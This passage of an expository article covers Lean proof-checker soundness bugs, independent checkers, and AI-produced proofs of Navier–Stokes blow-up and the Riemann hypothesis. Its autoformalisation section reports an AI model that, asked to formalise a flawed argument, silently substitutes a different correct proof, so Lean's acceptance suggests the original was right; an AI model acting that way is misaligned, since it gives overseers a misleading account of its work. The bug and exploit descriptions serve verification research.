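| String extraction (fixed in September) | The match between compiled code and its logical definition | Listing the theorem's axioms |
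| Memory overflow found through lean-zip | The runtime under a verified program | Testing the compiled program |
| Crash in lean-zip's archive reader | The specification, which didn't cover it | Testing the compiled program |

Patrick Hulin found the undeclared-variable bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel accepted certain definitions that contained a variable nobody had introduced, as if a theorem began "x is even" with no indication of what x was. Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026) play the bug down, with some justification, because only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a metaprogram already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

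After these two bugs, the developers reviewed the kernel again. Lean's notes on version 4.33.0, from 10 August 2026, list 12 changes to it. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible one. By contrast, *Lean4Lean* reported in 2024 that nobody had found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4's kernel does more work, since it handles nested inductive types itself. But AI models also search for bugs far more persistently than people used to, and a clean record partly reflects how hard anyone has looked. Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. AI agents found some in Rocq in early 2026, and Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. Paulson points out in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post about the Collatz affair, that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

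The last of Selsam's three routes was an overflowing reference count in Lean's runtime, which more care in the kernel's own rules could not have prevented. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can reuse the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, and a proof that pushes it past its maximum makes it wrap around to its lowest value. The runtime may then reuse memory that the kernel still needs, and an attacker could use this to prove False on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

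The string bug led to a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the security company Trail of Bits published in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. For one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean allows an author to prove a claim by running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. One calculation therefore proved that the result was empty, another proved that it wasn't, and Fermat's theorem followed from the contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. Whenever an author uses compiled code this way, Lean adds an axiom stating that the code gave the right answer, and this axiom appears in the theorem's list of axioms. The Flyspeck team accepted a similar risk when it ran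 its graph program outside Isabelle's logic.

Lean-zip shows what can go wrong around a verified program. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean as a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and verified it there. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data shorter than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it would be a weak specification on its own, but other proofs cover the compression format.

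Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published in To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break the program. He removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code had been verified, then gave the agent the rest, along with tools for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs. In about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults in the code around it.

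One fault was in the runtime, which reserved 24 + n bytes of memory to store n bytes. Because 64-bit arithmetic starts again from 0 at 2^64, the sum came to 23 if a file's stated size was 2^64 − 1 bytes. The program then tried to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. This fault affected every Lean program that stored data in this way, and proofs about such programs depended on the assumption that the runtime worked.

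The other fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. It used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make it request more memory than the computer had, and crash. Gopinathan compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which fuzzing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. Both results are good evidence that verification works where people apply it, but users run the whole program, so bugs in the unverified parts can still affect them.

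### Checking a proof outside Lean

A Lean session that has run a stranger's metaprogram cannot be trusted to check the stranger's proof, because the metaprogram may have tampered with the session's memory. The remedy is to export the proof, writing every definition and step to a file in the kernel's minimal language, and to check that file in a separate process. The file contains only data, so the checking process never runs the stranger's code. This is enough to protect against the bug that Hulin found.

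Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest, also compares the theorem with a trusted statement and allows only approved axioms. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, had asked for something of this kind with a simple example. One line of Lean makes the sign + on natural numbers mean multiplication, after which "1 + 0 = 0" has a valid proof. The official tools of the time accepted it and displayed exactly that misleading statement. No kernel could object, since 1 × 0 really is 0. (OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof raises a subtler version of the same problem.)

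But comparator did not stop the July bug. The meaningless expression was part of a definition, so it went into the exported file, and a fresh copy of the kernel skipped the same check. According to the notes on version 4.33.0, one of the other bugs fixed in August survives exporting too. The developers therefore advise anyone who needs to guard against malicious proofs to run an up-to-date nanoda as well.

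They have also promised to support more independent checkers. Lean (2026) had already argued in June that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs, which is true whether or not the kernels fail independently. The Arena now includes checkers written in COBOL and in the typesetting language TeX. Its 36 checkers are less varied than their number suggests. For example, kefir and kefir-wasm are the same version of one program compiled in two ways. Still, a developer who sees one checker disagree with 30 others on a test knows where to look for a mistake. Agreement among all of them is less conclusive, because the proof may be correct or they may all have missed the same error.

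### Proving that a checker is sound

More checkers make a shared failure less likely, but a proof that a checker never accepts a false theorem would rule out a whole class of failures, including the July bug. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026) reports that writing it exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel, and that by early 2026 he had verified large parts of lean4lean. Problems in the underlying theory remained open. Carneiro had earlier proved that Lean's logic is consistent relative to a standard theory of sets, but that proof does not directly cover nested inductive types, where the July bug occurred.

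Two newer checkers, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust), have soundness proofs. In the Arena results of 28 November, neither wrongly accepted any of the 97 invalid proofs or wrongly rejected any of the 150 valid ones. Each gave no verdict on three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones, including a real development of 863 megabytes. Con-leche checked Mathlib in 17 minutes of processor time and con-ron in just under 10, compared with 34 for the official kernel, though the fastest unverified checker took about one minute. Both also accepted a 1.5-gigabyte test file called navier-stokes-euler, apparently a formal proof about the equations of fluid flow.

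Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, limits what a soundness proof can achieve. A consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it has mechanical rules and includes basic arithmetic. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct proof in Lean's logic, and that someone proves, using only that logic, that the checker never accepts a proof of False. It would follow that Lean's logic contains no correct proof of False, which means it is consistent. Lean's logic would then have proved its own consistency, which is possible only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent logic proves everything, so the soundness proof would be worthless.

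A useful soundness proof must therefore assume something beyond the logic it is about. For Lean, that assumption is about very large infinite sets. Lean arranges its types in levels, called universes, so that the type of all types on one level belongs to the next level up. This avoids the kind of paradox that made Frege's system inconsistent. Carneiro's consistency proof starts from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and adds inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities too large to reach by applying the usual operations to smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that any inaccessible cardinals exist.

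More universes require more inaccessible cardinals, but any finite number of universes requires only finitely many. A proof in Lean can mention only finitely many universes. Using higher universes, one can prove in Lean that Lean's logic restricted to a few lower universes is consistent. So each proof has a soundness theorem that covers it, but no single theorem proved within Lean's logic covers them all.

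This matters little in practice. Someone who doubts that Lean's logic is consistent will gain nothing from a soundness proof that relies on the same logic or a stronger one, but hardly anyone doubted Lean for that reason in July. Every fault in the table came from code, including code that nobody had made claims about, and none from the logic. Replacing trust in thousands of lines of C++ with trust in an assumption that set theorists have studied for decades is an improvement.

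The larger difficulties are that somebody must write the soundness proof and some checker must check it. The Arena's tests include a file called con-leche, apparently that checker's own Lean code, and 27 of the 36 checkers accept it. Con-leche is one of the 27, but its acceptance is no evidence that it is sound, because an unsound checker might accept a faulty proof of its own soundness. Even with a valid soundness proof, con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and on the runtime that produced the overflows described above. Con-ron doesn't need that runtime, but its users have to trust the Rust compiler instead.

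## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the match between paper and code

Even a bug-free proof checker cannot verify that the theorem in a Lean file is the one people care about, or that a paper published alongside it is correct. Both issues became important on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, announced in 2000, offering $1 million for a solution to each.

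### What OpenAI released

In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the equations are

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\Delta u + \nabla p = f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

The fluid has velocity u and pressure p. The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, νΔu is the friction inside the fluid, and ∇p comes from differences in pressure. The term f is an outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Friction evens out differences in speed, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether it always prevents a singularity, in which the speed grows without bound within a finite time.

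According to OpenAI's theorem, for every positive viscosity ν, there is a smooth force (one with derivatives of every order) that sets a resting fluid moving so that its top speed tends to infinity as time approaches 1, while its total energy stays bounded. The force acts in a bounded region for a limited time, and it stays smooth even at time 1, when the singularity forms.

The official problem has four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. In A and B, smooth flows with no outside force stay smooth forever, A in infinite space and B in a space that repeats periodically. In C and D, which allow an outside force, a smooth flow can break down in the same two settings. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. Because C allows a force and A does not, C can be true without A being false, so OpenAI's result leaves A open.

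Any incompressible flow, even one that blows up, satisfies the Navier–Stokes equation if the force f is defined to equal the left side. But when a flow blows up, f normally becomes infinite along with the velocity. OpenAI's flow is a spinning column that gets thinner as it speeds up. When the time remaining before blow-up falls by a factor of 100, the column becomes ten times thinner and its typical speed rises slightly more than tenfold. Its energy still falls to little more than a tenth, because its volume shrinks so quickly. Where the column joins the slower fluid around it, the required force would become infinite. The paper therefore adds rapid oscillations there, which carry momentum in a way that cancels the infinite part.

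OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents reached the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started, and that GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. The model that ran the agents was not public.

On 11 September the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. Before awarding the prize, the institute requires a proof to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, has questioned whether OpenAI drew on his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies that it did.

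### Does the Lean theorem state the Clay problem?

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls the Lean code the most important part of the release, because anyone can check it by machine without taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics. The machine check covers the theorem as stated in the file. That theorem is the Clay problem only if its definitions are right, and a small error in a definition can make a hard problem easy.

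Changing one condition on t in the Lean statement could turn a Millennium Prize Problem into an exercise. If the statement required the force f to be smooth only before time 1, for example, the proof would be easy. One could take a swirl that shrinks as it speeds up and define f as whatever force makes the equation hold. The force would become infinite at time 1, but the statement would allow that.

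Lean's conventions can hide such slips. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. A text defines n as the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers x and y. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. The text then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. In ordinary mathematics n and r are undefined, so the claim isn't about any number. But Lean's function for the least member of a set of natural numbers must return a number, and for an empty set it returns 0. So n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the claim without warning that the definition failed.

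Mathlib similarly sets a function's derivative to 0 wherever the derivative doesn't exist. If a formal version of the Navier–Stokes equations didn't require u and p to have derivatives, every term on the left would be 0 for a flow too jagged to have any, and that flow would count as a solution with no force.

Mistakes of this kind occur in large projects. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, who looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Lean had accepted the code, and Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems.

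OpenAI's announcement does not name anyone who compared its Lean statement with the official problem. The best outside opinion comes from Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, one of the three mathematicians who criticised the release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports his view that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. His paper with Bastounis and Circelli assumes this without comparing the definitions one by one. For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib publicly certified the statement. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which summarises a BBC report, notes that people have not verified OpenAI's result with the same confidence.

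A serious error in the statement still seems unlikely. The code is public, and OpenAI has critics with good reason to look for a flaw, so someone would probably have found an obvious one. Checking the statement carefully would also take far less work than reading the proof. It would mean confirming that the force stays smooth through time 1, that the energy condition is the official one, and that the theorem excludes every smooth solution with bounded energy, not just those of a special form.

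Even a perfect match with the official problem would not satisfy everyone. Scientific American reports that the problem is solved as written, but that many experts imagine it without the outside force that OpenAI's method depends on. Informal problem statements can also have loopholes. A contributor to Wikipedia's *Talk:Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness* says a 2010 paper by Jorma Jormakka exploits a defect in how the official problem defines outside forces. The comment is weak evidence about the paper, but it shows that people were already looking for such loopholes.

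### A wrong proof that becomes a correct one

Autoformalisation means using an AI system to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Bastounis and colleagues point out that people use the word for two tasks of very different difficulty. In the easier task, somebody has already translated the theorem correctly, and the AI must produce any Lean proof of it, with an informal proof as a guide. In the harder task, the AI must translate the whole text, including every definition, lemma and argument, without changing what any of it means. Lean can check whether the AI has succeeded at the easier task, but it cannot compare a formal argument with an informal one.

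Their simplest example is the inequality

$$x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0 \quad\text{for } x\ge -1.$$

They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof based on the claims that the left side equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 this product is −1, while the left side is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which does imply the inequality. When they asked the model to write "this argument" in Lean, it found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was right.

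In another test, they supplied a correct proof about symmetric matrices that begins with a change of coordinates. The model left that step out and gave a shorter argument, which is also correct.

The usual procedure makes such changes likely. The AI drafts a Lean proof, Lean reports errors, and the AI revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop rewards keeping the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the AI must find a different one before Lean will accept the proof.

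### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

The files OpenAI released describe the Lean code as a formalisation of "the results presented in" the paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared two passages of the paper with the closest Lean theorems and found that neither passage matches.

One passage is Lemma 8.6, about functions that repeat in two directions, like wallpaper. Given such a function F with average zero, the lemma finds a function φ with Nφ = F, where

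$$N=(\sqrt2-1)\frac{\partial}{\partial y_1}+\frac{\partial}{\partial y_2}.$$

This can be solved by writing F as a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole-number frequencies k = (k₁, k₂). Up to a constant factor, N multiplies each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, so finding φ means dividing by that number. The number is never 0 for the waves in F, but it can be close to 0. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03, and dividing by it makes the wave about 34 times larger. The paper uses the fact that the division enlarges a wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, where |k| is the size of the frequency.

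The smoothness of F makes up for the enlargement. Each further derivative of F that we can bound forces its high-frequency waves to be smaller by another factor of |k|. To bound m derivatives of φ, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, so the waves of F shrink like 1/|k|^(m+4). Taking m derivatives offsets m of these factors and the division offsets one more, which leaves 1/|k|³. If we measure |k| by its larger coordinate, exactly 8r pairs of whole numbers have size r. Together they contribute 8r/r³ = 8/r², and the sum over all r is finite.

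The Lean proof uses m + 5 derivatives and adds up terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴. If ‖F‖ with the subscript Cᵐ denotes the largest value that any derivative of F up to order m reaches, the two bounds are

$$\text{paper: } \|\varphi\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|\varphi\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The bound proved in Lean is weaker than the paper's because it requires control over five derivatives of F instead of four. The calculation with 8/r² suggests that the paper's bound is correct, but Lean has not checked that bound, so anyone who relies on it needs to check it by hand.

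The other passage is an estimate numbered (10.19), which comes near the end. To reach statement C, the paper must show that no other smooth flow with the same force escapes the singularity. It therefore proves that two flows with the same force and the same start are equal. Let w be the difference between their velocities. The proof looks at w inside a ball of radius R and needs a limit on how much the difference in pressure contributes at the edge of the ball. The two limits are

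$$\text{paper: } \frac{C}{R}\left[(B+1)B^{1/2}+R^{-3/4}B^{3/4}\right],$$

$$\text{Lean: } C\left[(B^{1/2}+1)\left(\frac{A}{R}+\frac{1}{R^2}\right)+R^{-7/4}B^{3/4}\right].$$

In these formulas, B measures how large w is in the ball, A measures how steeply w varies there, and C is a constant. The final terms agree, but only Lean's limit involves A. The paper bounds B in terms of A but doesn't bound A in terms of B, so its limit can't be derived from Lean's.

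The arguments also differ. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, which help recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof uses an easier special case of that theorem, together with an inequality that introduces A. Presumably this was less work to prove in Lean. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment before the singularity, while the paper's version holds only at almost every moment.

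Both limits look good enough. If B is at most about as large as A, the main term in each is roughly A^(3/2)/R when A is large. Friction reduces the difference between the flows at a rate proportional to A². This outweighs the main term unless A is tiny, in which case the term is negligible for a large ball. This calculation is rough, but it suggests two workable routes to the same conclusion rather than a hidden error.

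To find the mismatches, Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a bad translation and asked it about each passage, which took about three minutes each time. A leading prompt like this could easily produce a false alarm, but they put the relevant Lean code beside the paper's claims, so a reader can see that one has a 5 where the other has a 4. Two passages are too few to show how much of the paper differs from the code.

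They say they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about the theorem. If the Lean statement is right and the checkers worked, the theorem is true, whatever proof the paper gives. But OpenAI also concedes the main criticism with this reply. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one, and referees must treat the paper like any other long, unchecked manuscript, and one that many mathematicians complain teaches them little.

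People easily confuse the evidence for the paper with the evidence for the theorem. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and that confidence is reasonable. The blog post *Slopocalypse* suggests that perhaps nobody can trust the Lean check of Navier–Stokes. The mismatches between the paper and the code do not support this, since they weaken only the evidence for the paper.

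One possible remedy is to translate the Lean proof back into English and publish that. Bastounis and colleagues rightly object that somebody would still have to check the new translation, but a text that follows the code step by step should be easier to compare with it. In *Unit*, Coquand (2026) offers a partial test. His proof checker lists the definitions it had to open at each step, and a reader can compare them with those used in the written proof. An unexpected entry may point to a different argument, but Coquand warns that the lists can match even when the argument differs or the statement was translated wrongly.

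### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful autoformalisation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

Their proof builds on the example of the number n that does not exist, replacing x + y = n with any polynomial equation that has whole-number coefficients and contains n and at least nine other unknowns. A text defines n as the least natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, then says something about n. They argue that a faithful translator must first find out whether such an n exists, because if it doesn't, the text has no meaning to translate.

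Work on Hilbert's tenth problem led to a theorem that, for any program P, there is an equation of this kind that has a solution for a given n exactly when P stops on input n. So there is a least n without a solution exactly when P runs for ever on some input.

If we had a magic box that solved the halting problem, we could use it to check whether P stops on input 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. We would eventually find any input on which P runs for ever, but if there were none, we would keep checking without ever learning that. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method of using the box would always settle the question. They then show that adding alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n can make the question harder without limit.

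The theorem applies to a translator that must handle every possible text and always return either a faithful translation or a statement that none exists. It doesn't determine how hard any particular text is to translate. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, even though no program can solve the halting problem, and mathematicians prove theorems even though no method can decide every mathematical question.

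A translator could also decline to answer, ask the author whether n exists, or write the assumption into the translation, as "if there is such an n, then …". Bastounis and colleagues could object that this last option changes the text, which assumes that n exists. But readers would then see exactly what remains to be proved, which Lean's default value of 0 hides. A human translator would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the mathematics of the equation and not from the ambiguity of English.

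None of the practical failures depends on undecidability, and they are better explained by a procedure that stops as soon as Lean accepts something. Telling m + 4 from m + 5 doesn't require solving an undecidable problem, and experts found the errors in Meta's textbooks by reading them. The theorem does rule out a tool that always gives a correct verdict on every text, so a trustworthy tool would sometimes have to return "unknown".

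### The claim of a blow-up without a force

On 20 November 2026 Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can develop a singularity with no outside force. This is the version of the problem that many experts had in mind. If the claim is right and the starting flow meets Clay's conditions, it would disprove statement A and prove statement C again, since a force of zero is smooth.

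A key step in the paper relies on a file of numerical data, the numerical certificate, that Buckmaster and Alpöge did not release with the paper. The paper says it will follow. Without it, readers can examine the reasoning before and after that step but cannot check the step itself. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, written within about a week of the announcement, reports that the project's repository still listed the certificate as unreleased, and that nobody outside the team had reported checking that the formal statement correctly expresses the real problem.

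## The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, having worked with an internal version of Claude. He and Buckmaster posted their Navier–Stokes paper the same day without its data file, but the files for the Riemann proof were complete. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no conventional paper. A day later the organisations behind Lean and its library declared the proof correct, although nobody had read it.

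### What the hypothesis says about primes

The hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2, which puts it on the critical line. The positions of the zeros determine how far π(x), the number of primes up to x, can stray from the estimate li(x). Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, then

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{25}\quad\text{for all } x\ge 2657.$$

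For x = 1,000,000 this allows an error of about 550. The actual error is about 130, since there are 78,498 primes up to a million and the estimate is about 78,628. A single zero off the line would eventually push the error above any bound of this kind. If that zero's real part were 0.9, the error would at times grow almost as fast as x^0.9, but only for enormous x, because Platt and Trudgian's count rules out such zeros at low heights.

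Alpöge's method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. It doesn't cover every wider family of L-functions, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out. Hundreds of published results begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", according to the mathematician Yates in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and all of them now hold without that assumption.

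One such result concerns the Miller–Rabin test. Eric Bach proved in 1990 that, if the generalised hypothesis is true, every odd composite number n fails the test for some a below 2(ln n)². For 2,047 this limit is about 116. A program that tries every a up to the limit therefore determines whether n is prime, without random choices or any probability of error. But anyone who relies on such a program now also relies on Alpöge's proof.

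### How the argument works, in outline

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length a note in which Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Stepanov. Stepanov proved an analogue of the hypothesis that involves counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. In simplified form, he built a nonzero polynomial of degree D that has a zero of multiplicity M at every solution. Such a polynomial has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so the equation has at most D/M solutions. The bound improves if M grows faster than D.

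We can detect multiplicity by differentiating. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative are both 0 at 3, so 3 counts as a zero twice. Nobody knew how to copy this for the ordinary primes, because whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with the chain's length, about √X links for a sum over primes up to X.

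A whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and smaller than 1,000 can only be 0. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the proof uses a similar conflict between divisibility and size to limit how unevenly the primes are distributed, by constructing objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large.

### Four criteria

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, applies four criteria that the Xena blog had published on 12 November. That was eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody chose the criteria to suit this proof.

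*The statement of the hypothesis is correct.* This rules out a proof of something easier. Mathlib defines the hypothesis as the claim that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor equal to −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Excluding 1 doesn't weaken the statement. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Lean has to assign one, and the value that follows from Mathlib's definition is about −0.98, which isn't zero.

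The main danger is in the definition of ζ. Most introductions define it as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which works only when the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathlib assigns 0 to sums of this kind that don't converge, so if ζ were just this sum, every point in the strip would be a zero and the hypothesis would be false. Restricting the statement to points where the sum converges would make it trivially true, because ζ has no zeros there. Mathlib avoids both mistakes by defining ζ over the whole plane and proving that it agrees with the sum wherever the sum converges.

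*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this statement, more than a year before Alpöge's proof. The project also used the theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in sequences like 1, 5, 9, 13, which a badly wrong definition would probably have made impossible. Root.cz reports that since Alpöge's release, people have also used computers to derive some of the formal statement's concrete consequences for the primes. This is further evidence that the statement has the intended meaning.

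*The library compiles.* Dozens of people built it from Alpöge's files and got the same exported proof. The result therefore does not depend on its author's computer, and everyone who ran a checker checked the same proof.

*The code proves that statement.* A file can redefine familiar symbols, so volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the statement. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

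*The proof is valid.* Lean's kernel and several other checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, the two with soundness proofs, accepted the exported file. Checking the exported file kept any program hidden in Alpöge's code from interfering.

### What the individual checks found

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed record of his own checks. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he compiled all 175,187 files (17,374,215 lines) without an error. Nanoda accepted the proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds and con-leche in 3 minutes 15 seconds. Lean4lean also accepted every file, but five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of computing steps. The limit stops checks that take too long and has no effect on which steps count as valid, so the need to raise it is not a warning sign.

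The five main theorems depend on only three axioms, which are standard in Lean and used throughout Mathlib. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when they count hours on a clock. The third, a form of the axiom of choice, lets them pick a member of any collection that isn't empty. The theorems don't depend on `sorry` or on an axiom that compiled code gave the right answer, so the string bug that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem played no part.

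Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran similar checks and got the same results. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) counts 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on, all of which nanoda accepted. He ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, which could raise doubts about their independence, but the verdicts come from the checkers, his scripts are public, and Sutherland reached the same result separately.

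Since July, other AI-assisted work had found several ways to prove False in Lean, so Claude might have found another. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* argues that the proof can be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. But the formal statement could also be faulty, and the July bugs showed that two checkers can fail on the same proof for different reasons. The length of the proof after people shortened it is better evidence against an exploit. If a bug lets someone prove False, all the number theory around it is unnecessary, which is why Gopinathan could reduce the Collatz "disproof" to a few lines. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a much shorter version of Alpöge's proof, and it still needed about 76,000 lines.

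Rubinstein reported on 26 November that this version had passed all his checks, including a five-hour run with six kernels. His computers couldn't isolate the run from the rest of the system, but Sutherland's could, and a run there gave the same result.

### What people have published since

Several newspapers reported that the proof would fill 250,000 pages in ordinary language. On 23 November Alpöge said the number was a joke, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. He also admitted that the Lean code contained a lot of obvious rubbish, though it compiled. Rubinstein, Root.cz and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describe the more useful accounts that soon followed.

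| Version | Date | Length | State of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean library | 20 November | 17.4 million lines | Several checkers accept it |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | Depends on 13 unproved hypotheses |
| Sernau's compact Lean version | 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Several checkers accept it |
| rh-lean-roadmap's account | Late November | 1,687 pages | Largely AI-assisted, with no full human review |
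| Bartosz Naskręcki's account | Late November | 1,155 pages | Largely AI-assisted, with no full human review |
| Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* | 2 December | 6 pages | Too recent for a published review |

Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which limits a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two other estimates, which it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it fully proves. The Lean proof is good evidence that this approach works. But Lean has not checked Rubinstein's wording, so any of the 13 hypotheses could differ from what the code proves, just as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper differs from its code.

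MeteoWeb says that Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, removed the computational detail to show the central mechanism. Her six-page note is too short to prove from scratch everything that Rubinstein left open in 265 pages, so it must take most of that from elsewhere. It may still be the best place for a mathematician to start.

Root.cz reported that by the end of November people had raised minor technical and terminological points, but nobody had documented a serious error. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to further zeta functions. The extension's Lean code compiles, but it assumes three results from the literature as axioms, and someone still has to check that these match the published theorems. That claim is therefore much less secure than Alpöge's. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a different, 940-page proof of the original hypothesis without AI, but thezvi reports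 that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

The Clay Institute has been cautious, and its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one "of historic significance" but told the BBC that the prize rules dated from "a pre-AI era". On whether Alpöge should get the $1 million, he said, "We haven't decided", and The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* was still quoting him on 4 December. Alpöge had not yet published a paper, so the two years in print that the rules require had not begun. The delay is therefore little evidence that the institute doubts the proof.

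### Is running a checker a social process?

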